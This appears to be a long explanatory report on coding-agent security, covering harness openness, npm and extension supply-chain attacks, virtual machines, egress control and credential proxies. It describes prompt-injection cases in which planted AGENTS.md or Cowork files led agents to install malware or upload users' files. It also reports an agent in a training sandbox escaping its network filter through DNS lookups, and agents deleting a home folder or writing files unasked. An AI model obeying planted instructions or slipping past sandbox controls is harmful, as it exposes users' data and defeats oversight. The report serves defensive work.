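An open-source harness addresses part of the complaint, because anyone can read its code. OpenAI publishes the code of Codex CLI, so a suspicious user can check what it sends, remove the parts they dislike and build their own copy. But Claude Code developers learned of the email leak from traces in their session histories. If the harness had been open, a reader could have found the line that gave the model the address, though they might not have predicted what the model would do with it.

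The user still has to trust that the package they install matches the published code, unless they build it themselves. Open code also does not limit what the model does. When Codex deleted Matt Shumer's home folder, the error was in a command the model wrote, so reading the harness's source would not have revealed it.

Open-source software can also be badly written. OpenCode, a popular open-source coding agent, has about 161,000 stars on GitHub, which users give to projects they like. wren.wtf's *Stop Using OpenCode* is a long and very rude attack on it. The author, a programmer, ran OpenCode with a model on their own Mac and then read its source. The post gives the exact version examined, so readers can check the criticisms.

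The most important problem concerns files outside the project. OpenCode is supposed to ask before the agent touches them. The author says it detects such access by searching the command's text for patterns, so it asks only when the command is written in a form it recognizes. Command rules in general have this weakness.

The prompts also encourage users to approve requests. The user can answer yes, no or always, but not never. When the author refused to let a sub-agent read a file in a temporary folder, OpenCode shut the sub-agent down and lost its unfinished work. The author expects such prompts to cause approval fatigue, and argues that "human fallibility should not be load-bearing" for a rule as basic as keeping the agent out of other folders.

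Other faults could cause accidents. To save space, OpenCode discards the results of older tool calls when the agent hands control back to the user. If a user tells the agent to read a specification and then interrupts to correct a mistake, OpenCode may delete the specification from the model's context, and the model continues writing code without it. In planning mode, OpenCode tells the model that it can't write anywhere, although the model can write to one folder. The author has seen cases where the model wrote there without being asked and others where it refused to write there when told to.

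The review shows that popularity is a poor substitute for inspection, but one hostile review of a single version can't establish that open-source harnesses are worse than closed ones. Openness helped by letting a stranger find and publish these problems, but people who don't read code benefit only if someone else reads it and the developers act on the findings.

### The price of choosing another harness

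Price may keep developers on a vendor's software whether or not they trust it. Gold notes that Claude and Codex have flat-rate subscriptions at $100 and $200 a month, which are subsidized by investors and are enough for most full-time developers. If a plan works only in the vendor's own harness, a subscriber who prefers Pi or OpenCode has to pay separately for each request. That added expense can keep most people on the vendor's harness even if the vendor allows others.

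A vendor would have a fair argument for such a restriction. To save work, model servers store their processing of the beginning of a conversation and reuse it when the next request starts with the same text. wren.wtf found that OpenCode often changes that early text. For example, the text includes the current date, so the whole conversation has to be reprocessed when a session runs past midnight. On the author's Mac, reprocessing a long conversation could take ten minutes. With a flat-rate plan, the vendor would pay for the extra processing.

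The restriction still means that people who distrust the vendor's software have to install it to use the model affordably. Running it in a virtual machine is one way to keep the cheaper plan without giving the program access to the host.

### What moving the software into a guest changes

A virtual machine deals well with programs that alter the computer and poorly with those that send data out.

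| Complaint | If the vendor's software runs only in a guest | What the user still has to deal with |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Browser manifests | The app can write them only for browsers in the guest | Any accounts logged in on those browsers |
| Large downloads and background programs | They use the guest's disk and stop when it shuts down | The guest's disk takes up space on the host |
| Usage data | It describes the guest | Turning it off |
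| Email address in web requests | No change | The address belongs to the account, which works the same anywhere |
| Hidden time zone and proxy markers | They would describe the guest's settings | The vendor still sees the user's internet address |
| Plans tied to a harness | No change | The same terms and prices |
| Commands from a dishonest provider | They reach only the guest | Harmful code in the finished project |

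Cleaning up is simple because deleting the guest also deletes every manifest, log, cache and background service in it, including files that nobody has discovered yet. On the host, Hanff needed a terminal and some knowledge of macOS to find seven small files, and the app would recreate them the next time it started.

This works only if all of the vendor's software is in the guest. Denicola keeps his agents in a virtual machine but controls them from the vendors' desktop apps on his other computers, where those apps can still write anything. A user worried about this could run only the terminal version of the agent, inside the guest, and connect to it over SSH.

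Desktop apps don't always work in a virtual machine. One Hacker News user installed Claude Desktop in a macOS guest but never got Cowork to run, because it tried to start its own virtual machine inside the guest. Another user explained that Apple's software allows only some combinations of nested virtual machines, and only on recent Macs.

The guest limits what data leaves the machine mainly by containing less of it. Claude Code can't send Anthropic a tax return that isn't in the guest. Users can also sign up with an email address they use for nothing else, so that a leak like November's does them little harm. Limiting where the guest can connect reduces the number of strangers who might receive the address, and it is better to set those limits outside the vendor's program. Anthropic warns in its documentation for administrators that when one kind of proxy setup fails, part of the desktop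 app connects directly until its next start, "with no warning". It advises companies that can't accept this to block direct connections on their own network.

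## How installers, updates and packages bring in malicious code

Long fears malicious packages more than anything Claude might do on purpose. Most of the attacks reported between August and November 2026 did not depend on the model making a bad decision, which partly supports him. Nobody has counted both infections and the model's mistakes on the same machines, so the share of the total danger that comes from installed software is unknown.

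### From a web page to a running program

Anthropic's *Advanced setup* recommends installing Claude Code on a Mac or Linux computer with one line:

`curl -fsSL https://claude.ai/install.sh | bash`

The first half of the command downloads a script from Anthropic's website. The vertical bar passes the script to Bash, which runs it under the user's account, and the script then downloads Claude Code. The user doesn't see the script or the program before it runs. OpenAI lists the same method first for installing Codex.

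The encrypted connection shows that the script came from the named site, so the user relies on the vendor to keep that site secure. Opening an ordinary downloaded installer is similar, since it also lets the vendor's code do anything the user's account can do. But running the script directly skips some checks. On Windows, a setting called the execution policy can block script files, but Anthropic says the policy doesn't affect its PowerShell installer because the command runs the downloaded text directly. OpenAI began signing its PowerShell installer in October 2026, according to *Install and Update Codex CLI* (2026), an independent guide. OpenAI's usual command also runs the text directly, so the signature helps only people who save the script and check it first.

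Attackers exploit the habit of copying installation commands by making counterfeit download pages. They copy the vendor's installation page, change the address in the command, and get the copy into search results or advertisements. A victim who pastes the command, which looks right, runs the attacker's script. Signatures on the genuine program don't help, because the victim never downloads it. With a package manager, which installs software by name, the command contains no address, but a user can still get the name wrong.

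### Packages and their install scripts

Most JavaScript projects get their packages from npm, a public registry with an installer of the same name. When someone runs `npm install`, npm reads the project's list of packages and downloads them, along with the packages they depend on, which can number in the hundreds. A package can include an install script, a command for npm to run as soon as it has unpacked the files. A malicious script can therefore run before anyone uses the package.

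Malware can also run after installation. *Malicious npm Package indexed-btree Hid Its Loader in Runtime Code Before Removal* (The Hacker News, September 2026) described a package with millions of recorded downloads that used no install script. Its malicious code was hidden in the part that runs when a program uses the package. In the failing-test example, that could be when the agent runs `npm test`.

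Attackers can take over a package that people already trust. Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports ten malicious versions of a tool for generating code. All ten had valid provenance, a signed record of where and how a package was built. Checking provenance can reveal a package built on an unknown machine, but not a malicious version that an attacker produced through the project's normal build system.

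The systems that publish packages can have faults too. Adebayo (2026), in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers*, describes a weakness in the feature that lets a project's build system publish to npm without a permanent password. The weakness left more than 1,500 packages with 10 million downloads open to attack, but this count does not show how many were actually attacked.

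Other attackers publish their own packages and wait for people to install them. In *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads*, Arghire (2026) traces one such campaign, MALFEX, back to August 2023. It consisted of only eight packages.

Malicious code can also get in when a coding agent chooses a dependency itself. If a user asks for a calendar widget, the model may write an `npm install` command with a package name from memory, and the harness runs it. The package may be abandoned, or the model may have invented the name. An attacker who knows which names models tend to invent can register one and publish malware under it. A developer might look at the package's page before installing it, while an unattended agent can install it within seconds. This risk depends partly on the model's judgment, so the two kinds of danger overlap.

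### The tampered Claude Code extension

An editor extension is an add-on that runs inside a programmer's editor, usually with the editor's own access to files and the network. On October 29, 2026, attackers placed a tampered version of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in the marketplace run by Cursor, an AI code editor. CyberSec24's *Malicious Claude Code Extension Hit Up to 5,000 Cursor Users* (2026) and Rojas (2026), in *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential*, together give this sequence:

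1. The attackers obtained an access key held by Fireworks AI, a company Cursor used for training and running AI models.
2. The key let them read stored records of coding-agent sessions, mostly from 2025. Some of the records still contained API credentials.
3. The attackers used those credentials to enter other Cursor systems and steal more data.
4. With a credential from that data, they put the tampered extension directly on the cache, the store of files from which the marketplace serves downloads.

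Because of the last step, the extension appeared under Anthropic's verified name, although Anthropic had not built or published it. It stayed up for about 11 hours. Cursor updates extensions automatically by default, and the malicious code ran as soon as the extension loaded, even if the user never opened it.

According to Cursor's *セキュリティに関するお知らせ*, the Japanese version of its security notice, the code reported details such as the computer's name, the user's Git email address and the names of environment variables. It also tried to set up permanent SSH access. Bot Mutiny's *Cursor Says Malicious Claude Code Extension on Its Marketplace Tried to Install* (2026) cites Cursor's statement that this could work only in "highly unusual circumstances", when the user had started the editor with administrator rights.

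Cursor removed the extension, temporarily closed the whole marketplace, replaced its keys and rebuilt the service. The hosting provider helped take the attackers' server offline. Anthropic released a clean version within hours, but anoni.net's *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026) warns that installing it doesn't remove what the malicious version left behind.

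News reports say up to 5,000 developers were exposed, which is an upper limit on how many could have received the extension. Cursor's original notice gave no figure. The attackers could probably log in to far fewer people's computers.

The attack also shows how a vendor's data collection can create a software security problem. Session records contain whatever the agent read, and these records had reached a third company. CyberSec24 reports that fewer than 0.05% of Cursor's users had records exposed, yet the credentials in them were enough to start an attack on people whose own records were not exposed.

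A virtual machine would have kept the code off the host only if the editor had also run inside it. An extension installed in an editor on the host runs on the host, even if the agent's commands run in the virtual machine.

Attackers can also publish malicious extensions under names that others have abandoned. Several AI editors are based on Microsoft's VS Code but get extensions from Open VSX, a separate marketplace. Koi's *A single inherited config file put millions of developers at risk* found that these editors recommended extensions whose names anyone could claim there. The Eclipse Foundation, which runs Open VSX, responded by verifying the names Koi had flagged. Koi has a commercial interest in the issue because it sells protection against malicious extensions, but a Cursor user described the same problem in the forum post *Flawed extension scanning*. While copying the user's extensions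 from VS Code, Cursor installed a stranger's malicious extension with the same name as one of them.

### Files that tell an agent what to install

The harness usually starts a local MCP server with a command from a settings file. Some of these commands fetch the latest version of a package each time they run, so a server that was harmless last week can run new code today. A plugin can bundle MCP servers with hooks and instructions, so installing one plugin may add several programs.

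An attacker can also instruct the agent to install malicious code. In October 2026 the company Forever Security described an `AGENTS.md` file that had appeared in a customer's Downloads folder. Developers use files with this name to give coding agents standing instructions. According to anoni.net, this one looked like ordinary engineering guidelines but contained instructions for Codex to change its machine-wide settings, add an MCP server chosen by the attacker and install a malicious npm package, `function-color`. Forever's product blocked the package, and npm later removed it.

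The researchers didn't know how the file got there, but a website can place a file in the Downloads folder without the user clicking anything. Codex follows `AGENTS.md` only in trusted folders, and Downloads becomes one once the user has worked there. When the researchers reproduced the attack in isolation, Codex ran the program in more than 90% of attempts, though most of the tests used a harmless substitute.

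The researchers also wrote a similar file for Claude Code, though nobody has found one in a real attack. In about half the tests, Claude Code redirected its connection from Anthropic to their server, which would let an attacker capture the login token. Forever argues that neither vendor has a bug to patch, because agents are supposed to follow these files. The vendors could still treat Downloads differently from a project folder, since most downloaded files come from strangers.

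A worm reported the same month used packages, repositories and coding agents. dasTECHNO's *npm-Wurm testmetest* (2026), a German article based on work by the security company JFrog, says the worm hijacked 42 GitHub repositories belonging to 11 owners. The malware starts through Claude Code, Gemini, Cursor or VS Code, so a developer can trigger it just by using one of these tools on an infected project.

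| Attack | Route | Reported scale | Response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MALFEX, from August 2023 | The attackers' own npm packages | 8 packages, 40,000 downloads | Public warning in October 2026 |
| OpenAPI React Query Codegen, August 2026 | New versions of an existing npm package | 10 malicious versions | Public warning |
| indexed-btree, September 2026 | npm package that ran malicious code in use | Millions of downloads | Removal of the package |
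| `function-color`, October 2026 | Instruction file for Codex, then an npm package | One customer's computer | A security product blocked it, and npm removed it |
| testmetest, October 2026 | npm and hijacked repositories | 42 repositories, 11 owners | Advice on which files to check |
| Claude Code extension, October 2026 | Editor marketplace and automatic updates | Up to 5,000 people exposed | Cursor closed and rebuilt its marketplace |

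Only the `function-color` attack required the model to follow planted instructions. The other five could have infected a developer working without an agent, although an agent might install such packages more often than a developer would. None of the six came through Anthropic's or OpenAI's own update service.

### Which installations update themselves

The installation method determines who can put new code on the computer, and when. The table combines Anthropic's documentation with *Install and Update Codex CLI*.

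| Installation | Who starts an update | Main check on the download |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code, install script | Claude Code, in the background | The updater refuses a release it can't verify |
| Claude Code, npm | Claude Code, if it can write to npm's global folder | npm's checksums |
| Claude Code, Homebrew or WinGet | The user, unless they turn on automatic upgrades | The package manager's checksums |
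| Claude Code, apt, dnf or apk on Linux | The user or the system's normal upgrade process | The package manager checks Anthropic's signature |
| Codex, install script | The user, with the exception described below | The installer compares the download with the release's checksums |
| Codex, npm, Homebrew or WinGet | The user | The package manager's checksums |

A checksum is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if the file changes. Users can therefore detect a damaged or altered download, but an attacker who controls the server may be able to replace both the file and its checksum. A signature offers stronger protection because forging one requires the vendor's private key.

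Anthropic publishes a signed list of checksums with each release of Claude Code. It also signs the macOS and Windows programs, but not the Linux ones, so it advises Linux users who use the install script to check the program against the list themselves. They have to import Anthropic's key and compare its fingerprint, download the list and its signature, verify the signature, and compare the program's checksum with the list. Probably few people do this. Installing through apt gives Linux users the same assurance with less work, because apt checks the signature every time.

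A valid signature shows only that Anthropic released the program. Anthropic itself released the versions of Claude Code that leaked email addresses and the version of Claude Desktop that wrote manifests for browsers that weren't installed.

Anthropic also lets users choose how quickly they get new versions. The default channel, `latest`, delivers each release as soon as it comes out. The `stable` channel is usually about a week behind and skips releases with major faults. Homebrew's ordinary `claude-code` package follows `stable`.

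### The Codex background server

Users normally update Codex themselves by running `codex update` after Codex shows a notice about a new version. But according to *Install and Update Codex CLI*, since version 0.157.0 (September 25, 2026), Codex has by default started a background server for eligible interactive sessions, and that server can update itself.

If the user installed the latest version rather than a specific one, the server checks for a new release five minutes after it starts and then every hour. When it finds one, it runs the installer and restarts. A newly installed server keeps its program in a separate folder, so its updates don't affect the `codex` command. But a server first started from an older script installation shares a folder with the command, so its updates can change which version of `codex` the user runs.

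The guide's account of the update schedule and the separate folders is well supported, because it quotes OpenAI's README for the server. The guide states in its own words that the server starts by default. OpenAI's later release notes are consistent with that statement but don't prove it. Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026) reproduces those notes, which list the command `codex agents --no-daemon` in version 0.167.0 of November 5. A daemon is a background program, so an option to run without one suggests that Codex otherwise uses one.

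Users can turn the updates off by setting `autoUpdateEnabled` to false under `updater` in `~/.codex/app-server-daemon/settings.json` and then running `codex app-server daemon restart`. Stopping the server isn't enough, because the updater is a separate process that keeps running until the computer restarts. Users who chose a specific version of Codex keep it unless they run the server's own update command, which makes the installation eligible for automatic updates again.

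OpenAI calls the server experimental, and updating a long-running program is sensible. But people who chose Codex because it let them decide when to update may not know that part of it now updates without waiting for them.

### Defenses and how attacks get past them

Pinning means telling an installer to use one exact version. For packages, a lockfile records the exact version and checksum of everything a project uses, including indirect dependencies. A project that installs strictly from its lockfile won't pick up a malicious version published later. Pinning doesn't help if the chosen version is already malicious. An agent that can edit the project can also change the lockfile when it adds a package, so the user should read changes to that file as carefully as changes to the code.

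Claude Code users can install a specific version, but staying on it also requires setting `DISABLE_AUTOUPDATER` to 1 to stop automatic updates. The `minimumVersion` setting prevents downgrades but still allows updates to any newer release.

npm's `--ignore-scripts` option installs packages without running their scripts. This blocks a common way for malware to start, but it would not have stopped indexed-btree, whose malicious code ran only when a program used the package. Some legitimate packages also need their install scripts. Claude Code's npm package uses one to put the program in place, so users who block scripts everywhere have to make an exception or install it another way.

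Some package managers can enforce a waiting period by ignoring any version younger than a chosen number of days. The delay is meant to give researchers and automated scanners time to find most malware before users install it. The tampered Claude Code extension was available for about 11 hours, so a one-day delay would have avoided it. Relying too much on a delay is risky, however, since MALFEX began three years before the October 2026 report. For ordinary packages, a delay still causes little inconvenience, because projects rarely need a version on the day it is released.

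Package managers such as Homebrew and apt mostly don't add an independent review of these agents. Anthropic runs its own apt repository, so apt users get Anthropic's builds with easier signature checks. Homebrew moved to Codex 0.163.0 13 minutes after OpenAI released it, according to *Install and Update Codex CLI*, which left little time for anyone to look for malware. WinGet, Microsoft's package manager, was three releases behind on October 15, but only because requests to add the new versions were waiting for approval. The practical benefit of a package manager is that users usually decide when to update.

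**Installing only in a virtual machine.** A virtual machine limits the damage from an infection and makes cleaning up easier, though it doesn't make infection less likely. Someone who had received the tampered extension in one could have deleted the whole machine and replaced any keys stored on it, without searching for the files that the clean version didn't remove.

A user who builds a disposable guest for every task and installs the latest version of everything risks installing a new malicious release each time. Starting from a saved image or a lockfile avoids this. Nagashima and Stapelberg give each project its own guest, which also helps.

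These defenses work better together because a waiting period and a lockfile reduce the number of malicious packages that arrive, while the virtual machine limits the damage from those that get through. Disabling scripts is also worth trying, but it is the first defense to drop if it breaks the project.

### The case for automatic updates

The main objection to delaying updates is that old versions have known security flaws. Three flaws in Claude Code let a downloaded project run code before the user agreed to trust it. A user who had turned off updates would still have had those flaws after attackers could read about them.

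Recent versions of Codex fixed two similar faults that weakened the barrier many users rely on. Releasebot lists a November 13 fix for `codex exec`, the command for running Codex without a conversation. Codex now keeps a project's settings and MCP servers disabled in folders the user hasn't trusted, even when the user has allowed writing in the workspace. On November 18, OpenAI fixed a fault that could make helper threads lose their sandbox restrictions.

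Waiting to update also had a drawback in Claude Code, where people who chose the more cautious `stable` channel went longer without the safeguard against the email leak.

Users can't easily install the security fixes and delay everything else. The November 13 release of Codex, for example, also added tabs for side chats and a search for old tasks. OpenAI published nine numbered releases between October 27 and November 18, too many for most people to examine. If vendors released urgent security fixes separately, cautious users could install those immediately and delay the new features.

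For most people, automatic updates are probably the better choice for the harness itself. The known attacks came through packages, marketplaces and planted files, while the updates fixed vulnerabilities that the vendors had confirmed. That could change quickly if attackers took over a vendor's release system, because the updater would then deliver malware to almost everyone within hours. Users who run the harness in a virtual machine can accept that risk more easily.

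Packages are different because there are far more of them and strangers publish most of them. Waiting a few days to install a new version is reasonable unless it fixes a serious flaw. Even Long, whose biggest fear is malware, has Ubuntu patch his kernel while the computer is running. A virtual machine also depends on prompt updates to the host's hypervisor.

### Data that would settle the question

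Most published figures count opportunities for malicious code to run. Download counts include repeat downloads by automated systems, and counts of hijacked repositories don't include how many people opened them. The most useful missing figure is the number of computers on which malicious code ran.

For each of those computers, investigators would need to know whether a person, an agent or an automatic update had started the installation. If it was an agent, they would also need to know whether planted text had misled it or it had chosen a bad package on its own. Security companies that monitor developers' machines could collect this information. Forever's product, for example, stopped `function-color` as it was being installed.

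They could then compare developers who use agents with similar developers who don't. Agents may install more packages and check them less, but they might also choose better packages than a hurried person would. The study would have to record accidental deletions and leaks by the model on the same machines, using the same definition of serious harm. Zhong and colleagues' collection of reports can't provide this data because it covers only agents that misused files.

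If developers who use agents were infected about as often as those who don't, the case for a virtual machine would apply to anyone who installs packages. If agent users had more infections and agents caused most of the extra ones, limiting which packages an agent may install could prevent more harm than improving its behavior in other ways.

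## What a virtual machine leaves exposed

A virtual machine keeps a malicious package away from the host's files, but the guest also holds valuable things, because an agent can't do much without source code, a way to sign in to GitHub and a way to pay for the model. The virtual machine therefore gives most of the protection needed by someone whose worst loss would be a password manager or family photos kept on the host, but it may do little to protect an employer's code or the key to a live service, because the agent needs those inside the guest.

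### Two boundaries

Prasakis, who wrote the Mac microVM tool SideKernel, says a virtual machine has two boundaries. The south boundary faces the host and covers everything that passes between host and guest, such as shared folders and the clipboard. It is meant to stop the guest from harming the host. The north boundary faces every other machine, on the local network or the internet. The guest can send out the user's data or attack other computers across it, and outsiders can send in hostile instructions.

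The hypervisor isolates the guest from the host but doesn't restrict the guest's network access. With an ordinary internet connection, a program in the guest can contact any server that a program on the host can. SideKernel is much better at isolating the guest from the host than at controlling network traffic. Its only network control is a switch that blocks all outgoing traffic except to Anthropic's API, which Claude needs to work. Users can't add a package registry as a second exception, so they have to allow access to the whole internet to run `npm install`. The four rival tools that Prasakis tested all let users approve individual servers.

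SideKernel also leaves openings between the guest and the Mac, which Prasakis accepts for convenience. It automatically shares the current folder and lets the guest write to it. It makes any network port that opens in the guest available on the Mac, so a malicious program in the guest could offer a fake service there. Nobody has formally reviewed the tool's security.

Security companies have also reported flaws in the virtual-machine version of Cowork. Anthropic classed one report as "informative" and released no specific patch, according to Techzine's *Claude Cowork escapes from virtual machine*. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Anthropic had said an earlier report was not a security issue because an attacker would already need to be running code on the host. Cowork's move to the cloud protected most users from such flaws, but those who still run it locally remain exposed.

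### What KVM-Agent leaves open

KVM-Agent keeps shared folders and account passwords out of the guest, but Nagashima lists many remaining risks, most of which concern the north boundary.

**Tokens and spending.** An attacker with administrator rights in the guest can steal its tokens and do whatever they allow, including spending money. Nagashima points out that a budget alert doesn't stop spending, so the user needs a hard limit.

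KVM-Agent leaves internet access on because agents need packages and documentation. The guest connects through NAT, which lets several machines share one internet address. NAT generally blocks connections started from outside, but it doesn't restrict the ones the guest starts. A firewall inside the guest blocks the private addresses that printers, routers and other home devices use. But the agent has administrator rights, so it can remove those rules, as can any package it installs with those rights. Only a rule enforced outside the guest would still work if the guest were compromised, and users have to set that up themselves.

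Docker's microVM product for agents shares less of the clipboard than KVM-Agent does, according to Docker's *Isolation layers*. Programs in the guest can put text on the host's clipboard but can't read the text already there. This protects a copied password, but a malicious program could still replace a harmless copied command with a dangerous one. Docker advises users who have run untrusted code to check the clipboard before pasting.

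KVM-Agent keeps logs that help to diagnose faults, but an administrator in the guest can alter or delete the ones stored there, so they are poor evidence of what happened in an attack. Monitoring software on the host can't replace them. When companies evaluating Cowork asked why their security tools couldn't see inside its virtual machine, Anthropic said that the isolation containing Claude also kept the tools out. Administrators can collect event logs afterwards, but Anthropic accepts that this is not live monitoring.

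None of these measures changes what Claude Code sends to the model, as Anthropic warns. SideKernel's switch leaves one address open, and the code is sent there. For users who would rather run a model locally, KVM-Agent installs Ollama, which runs models inside the guest. It uses only the main processor, so large models will be slow.

### A stolen token outlives the machine

Suppose an agent in a disposable virtual machine runs `npm install`, and one of the packages is malicious. The virtual machine holds a GitHub token that covers all the user's repositories and a model API key with no spending limit, and it can connect to any address.

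The package can't read the host's files, but it can read the project and both secrets and send them to the attacker within seconds. The attacker can then download every private repository the token covers. If the token allows changes, the attacker can also alter the code in them, and other people may run that code. The model key lets the attacker run up charges on the user's account.

An attacker who has stolen this kind of token can still download the repositories after the user deletes the virtual machine. GitHub accepts the token from anyone who presents it, without checking that the request came from the user's virtual machine. Deleting the machine destroys the user's copy of the token, but the attacker's copy works until the token expires or the user revokes it.

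A short expiry date limits the damage from an unnoticed theft, but this protects logins less reliably. Some services also issue a refresh token, which a program uses to obtain new access tokens when old ones expire, and a thief who has it can do the same.

### Controlling where the guest can connect

Egress control limits which destinations a program can reach. Tracekit Box, the Firecracker system for running agents released in October 2026, has a strict version. Its virtual machines have no network card, so every connection has to go through a proxy on the host. When the agent installs a package, the following happens:

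1. The installer asks the proxy for a connection to a named host, such as `registry.npmjs.org`.
2. The proxy compares the name with the user's list. If it isn't there, the connection waits up to two minutes for someone at the host to approve it.
3. The proxy looks up the host's address itself and rejects private addresses, so the guest can't use an innocent-looking name to reach a device on the home network.
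4. The proxy connects to the address it checked. For an encrypted connection, it also checks that the request names the same host.

Leaving address lookups to the proxy closes an easily overlooked route for sending data out. A lookup sends the name to a server that the domain's owner controls, so a program can hide data in the name. *Tracekit Box* cites OpenAI's September 2026 report that an agent in a training sandbox had reached an outside chatbot through such lookups. The sandbox's network filter did not cover them.

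A list of approved hosts limits where an agent can send data, but not what it can send. Holloran (2026) points out in *Sandboxing Coding Agents* that a hijacked agent can publish a secret on an approved site without escaping its sandbox.

Anthropic learned from an outside researcher that a similar attack worked on Cowork. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and the attacker's API key. Claude followed the instructions and used the key to upload the user's other files to the attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy allowed the upload because `api.anthropic.com` was on its list of approved hosts. Anthropic now thinks of each entry on such a list as a "capability grant", because approving a host also approves everything a program can do there. It added a proxy that passes requests to its API only if they carry the virtual machine's own session token.

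Most hosts are harder to restrict than a vendor's own API. Holloran recommends a short list of allowed hosts and considers npm's registry a much smaller risk than all of GitHub. That is sensible, although anyone with an account can upload to the registry too. Default lists can be much broader. Docker warns about the `*.googleapis.com` entry in its own default list, and Anthropic's cloud sessions also allow it by default. One of Tracekit Box's ready-made lists allows a server that fetches packages for the Go programming language from any address named in the request, so the server can pass data to an attacker's domain.

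Egress control is still worth having because much malware sends stolen data to a server the attacker owns, and a short list of allowed destinations blocks that. The list is less effective against an attacker who has studied it.

### Keys the guest never holds

A credential proxy keeps the real credentials on the host. In Tracekit Box, the GitHub token in the guest is a placeholder, `tkbox_GH_` followed by 32 random-looking characters. When a program sends GitHub a request containing the placeholder, the proxy decrypts the request, replaces the placeholder with the real token and forwards the request. It does this only for destinations the user has chosen, and only in the part of the request meant for credentials. If GitHub's reply contains the real token, the proxy blanks it out.

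SideKernel keeps Claude's login outside the virtual machine, and Docker does the same with the keys to AI services. A package that searches the virtual machine finds only a placeholder, which is useless anywhere else.

The package can still use the key without holding it, because the proxy can't distinguish the agent's requests from those of malware in the same guest. The package could request any GitHub repository that the real token covers. But this access ends when the virtual machine stops, and the host can record each use.

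Docker's SSH agent forwarding, which is on by default, has the same weakness. It lets any process in the guest sign in through the host with the user's SSH keys, although the private keys never leave the host. (An SSH agent is an ordinary program that holds keys, not an AI agent.) If one of those keys gives access to all the user's repositories, limiting the GitHub token to one repository achieves little. KVM-Agent turns forwarding off.

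### The same package with tighter limits

Now suppose the user limits the GitHub token to one repository, protects that repository's main branch, sets a spending limit on the model key, and keeps the token and key behind a credential proxy. The guest can reach only GitHub, npm's registry and the model's provider.

| Target | Broad token, open network | Limited token, egress control and credential proxy |
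| --- | --- | --- |
| Host's files | Out of reach unless the package escapes | The same |
| Project's source code | It can read the code and send it anywhere | It can read the code, but has to send it through an approved host |
| User's other repositories | It can reach every one the token covers | Private ones are out of reach |
| Project's repository on GitHub | It can change any branch the token allows | It can change unprotected branches while the guest runs |
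| Model account | The attacker can use the key from anywhere | It can spend up to the limit while the guest runs |
| Devices on the home network | It can remove the guest's firewall and try them | The proxy refuses private addresses |
| Access after the user deletes the guest | Both stolen secrets still work | It has no copy of either secret |

The hypervisor does the same job in both setups, so all the improvement comes from controls on the north side. The one-repository token probably gives the most protection for the effort. It takes a few minutes to create and protects every other private repository even if the rest of the setup fails, whereas a list of hosts has to be updated each time a project depends on a new service.

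The project itself is still the weak point. The package could contain the attacker's GitHub token and use it to upload the source code to the attacker's account, much as in the Cowork case. Stopping this requires a proxy that checks which repository each request concerns, like the GitHub proxy in Anthropic's cloud sessions.

### Checking work before it reaches the host

The agent's work eventually leaves the guest, and malicious code can leave with it. Docker's product offers three arrangements, which Docker describes in detail:

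- **Direct mount** shares the project folder with permission to write, so the agent's changes appear on the host at once. This is what `sbx run` does unless the user chooses otherwise.
- **Clone mode** shares the repository as read-only, and the agent works on a private copy inside the guest. Its changes reach the host only when the user fetches them through Git.
- **A mountless sandbox** receives no project folder from the host.

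With a direct mount, the user should review the agent's changes before building the project, saving changes in Git or even opening the folder in an editor. Docker recommends treating the files like a contribution from a stranger. Checking Git's list of changes isn't enough, because it leaves out scripts in `.git/hooks`. Hard links can also let the agent change files outside the folder. A hard link is a second name for the same file, so if a project file is also linked from elsewhere on the disk, the agent's edits appear in both places.

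In clone mode, the agent can't change the host's copy, but it can still read the whole working folder, including files that Git ignores, such as a `.env` file containing passwords. Tracekit Box avoids this by leaving files like `.env` out of the copy it gives the guest.

Besides the project files, Docker gives supported agents a folder of skills, which are instructions and scripts that several sandboxes can share. If one sandbox can write to that folder, it can plant instructions that an agent in another sandbox follows. Docker says in one place that sandboxes can only read the folder by default and in another that they can write to it, so a cautious user would set the access explicitly.

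### How Tracekit Box combines the controls

Each of these controls has gaps that another can partly cover. *Tracekit Box* describes a system that applies them together and keeps a record of what leaves the guest. The system adds a signer, a host program that the agent can't reach. The signer checks each command the user starts, each outgoing connection and each returned file against a set of rules, and signs a record of its decision. If the signer stops responding, no new commands or connections can start.

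The agent's work comes back as a patch, a file that lists changes to other files. The signer has to approve every file in the patch before Tracekit Box writes any of them to the user's project. Some files also need the user's explicit consent, including instructions for automatic builds and tasks that an editor can run. `package.json` doesn't need this consent, though it defines what `npm test` does. Agents often have good reason to change it, so asking every time would be tiresome, but the user still has to read it.

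The paper reports these tests:

- All 13 scripted checks passed on a real KVM machine, in 28.5 seconds. In one, the proxy put a secret into a request to the right host. In another, it blocked an attempt to send the placeholder in a different part of the request.
- Fifteen fuzz tests, which feed a program large amounts of odd or damaged input, found nine faults. Six were in the network proxy, and the worst could have sent a real secret to the wrong website. The project has fixed all nine.
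- A demonstration produced 102 signed records, covering 7 commands and 39 connections. Tracekit Box held one connection for approval, which nobody gave, and refused another outright.

These are good results for a first release, but the developer chose the attacks, and each check covers one typical case. Nobody has yet told a capable agent to escape and watched what it tried. The faults in the proxy also fit Anthropic's experience that old, widely used components hold up better than the new software around them.

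The records cover only what crosses the boundary, not every program that runs inside the guest. In all the published examples, the signer ran under the same user account as the rest of the system, so another program under that account on the host machine could have forged entries. A valid record also can't show that an approved host received only harmless data or that the returned code is safe.

### Why partial protection still helps

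People who use virtual machines mostly accept these gaps, and argue that a barrier doesn't have to stop every loss to be worthwhile. Anthropic makes a similar case for containment in general. Better models and safeguards make failures less likely, but the damage from a single failure grows as agents get more access, so it makes sense to limit it.

The argument is most convincing about harm to the host. Even with the broad token and open network, the package in the example couldn't reach the user's browser logins or other clients' projects. In a virtual machine, Codex would have deleted the guest's home folder instead of Matt Shumer's. For theft through the network, the argument rests mainly on how the controls should work, because there are few measurements of how much theft they prevent in practice.

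Several people want to fill that gap. Nagashima plans to test KVM-Agent's host and network controls against an attacker who fully controls the guest. *Tracekit Box* proposes telling capable agents to get data or a key out, then reporting where the system stops them. Anthropic has called for shared benchmarks and for attack tests that involve several vendors.

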